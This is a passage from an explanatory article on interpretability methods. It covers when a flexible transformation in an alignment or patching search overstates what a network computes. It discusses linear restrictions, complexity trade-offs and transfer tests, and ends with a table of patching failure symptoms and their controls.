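Using a more flexible transformation also changes conclusions about trained networks. On the IFF task, linear searches do much worse in the third layer, which earlier suggested that the network no longer held the two operands separately. This drop disappears when the search uses a flexible transformation.

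Researchers have three ways to respond, and each has limits:

- **Allow only linear transformations.** In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while a flexible search scored near 100% even before the model had learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify the restriction, and linear accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own. A linear search can also find a dormant route.
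- **Weigh accuracy against complexity.** The experimenter can report the score for each level of flexibility, alongside the same search on an untrained copy. Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.
- **Demand transfer.** When the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible search scored poorly. It did well on new sentences with familiar names, so a random split of the data isn't enough.

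For logical operators, the test set should therefore contain new words or numbers and, where possible, an operator that the search never used. Such a test can detect directions that don't generalize, such as those that worked for dog/cat but failed on fox/owl.

### Symptoms and controls

| Failure | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed flip | The patched run's scores equal the source run's exactly | Use pairs in which a live bypass differs |
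| Dormant route | One direction has a much larger effect than the whole component | Patch only the part of the direction that the next weights read, and test on new pairs |
| Unfamiliar state | Some neurons are active only in patched runs, or patched activations are far from natural ones | Penalise the distance during the search, and repeat the patch in other contexts |
| Two copies | Single patches fail in one direction and work in the other | Patch both sites together |
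| Backup | A later component switches on after the patch and the answer stays the same | Patch both sites together, or hold the later component at its base value |
| Broken chain | A changes m and m changes the answer, but A doesn't change the answer | Give m the value it takes when A changes |
| Rival explanations | Several algorithms predict the result of every patch | Look for a patch on which they differ, and report any rivals that remain |
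| Overly flexible search | The search also succeeds on an untrained network, or fails on new words | Restrict the search to linear subspaces, and hold out words and an operator |
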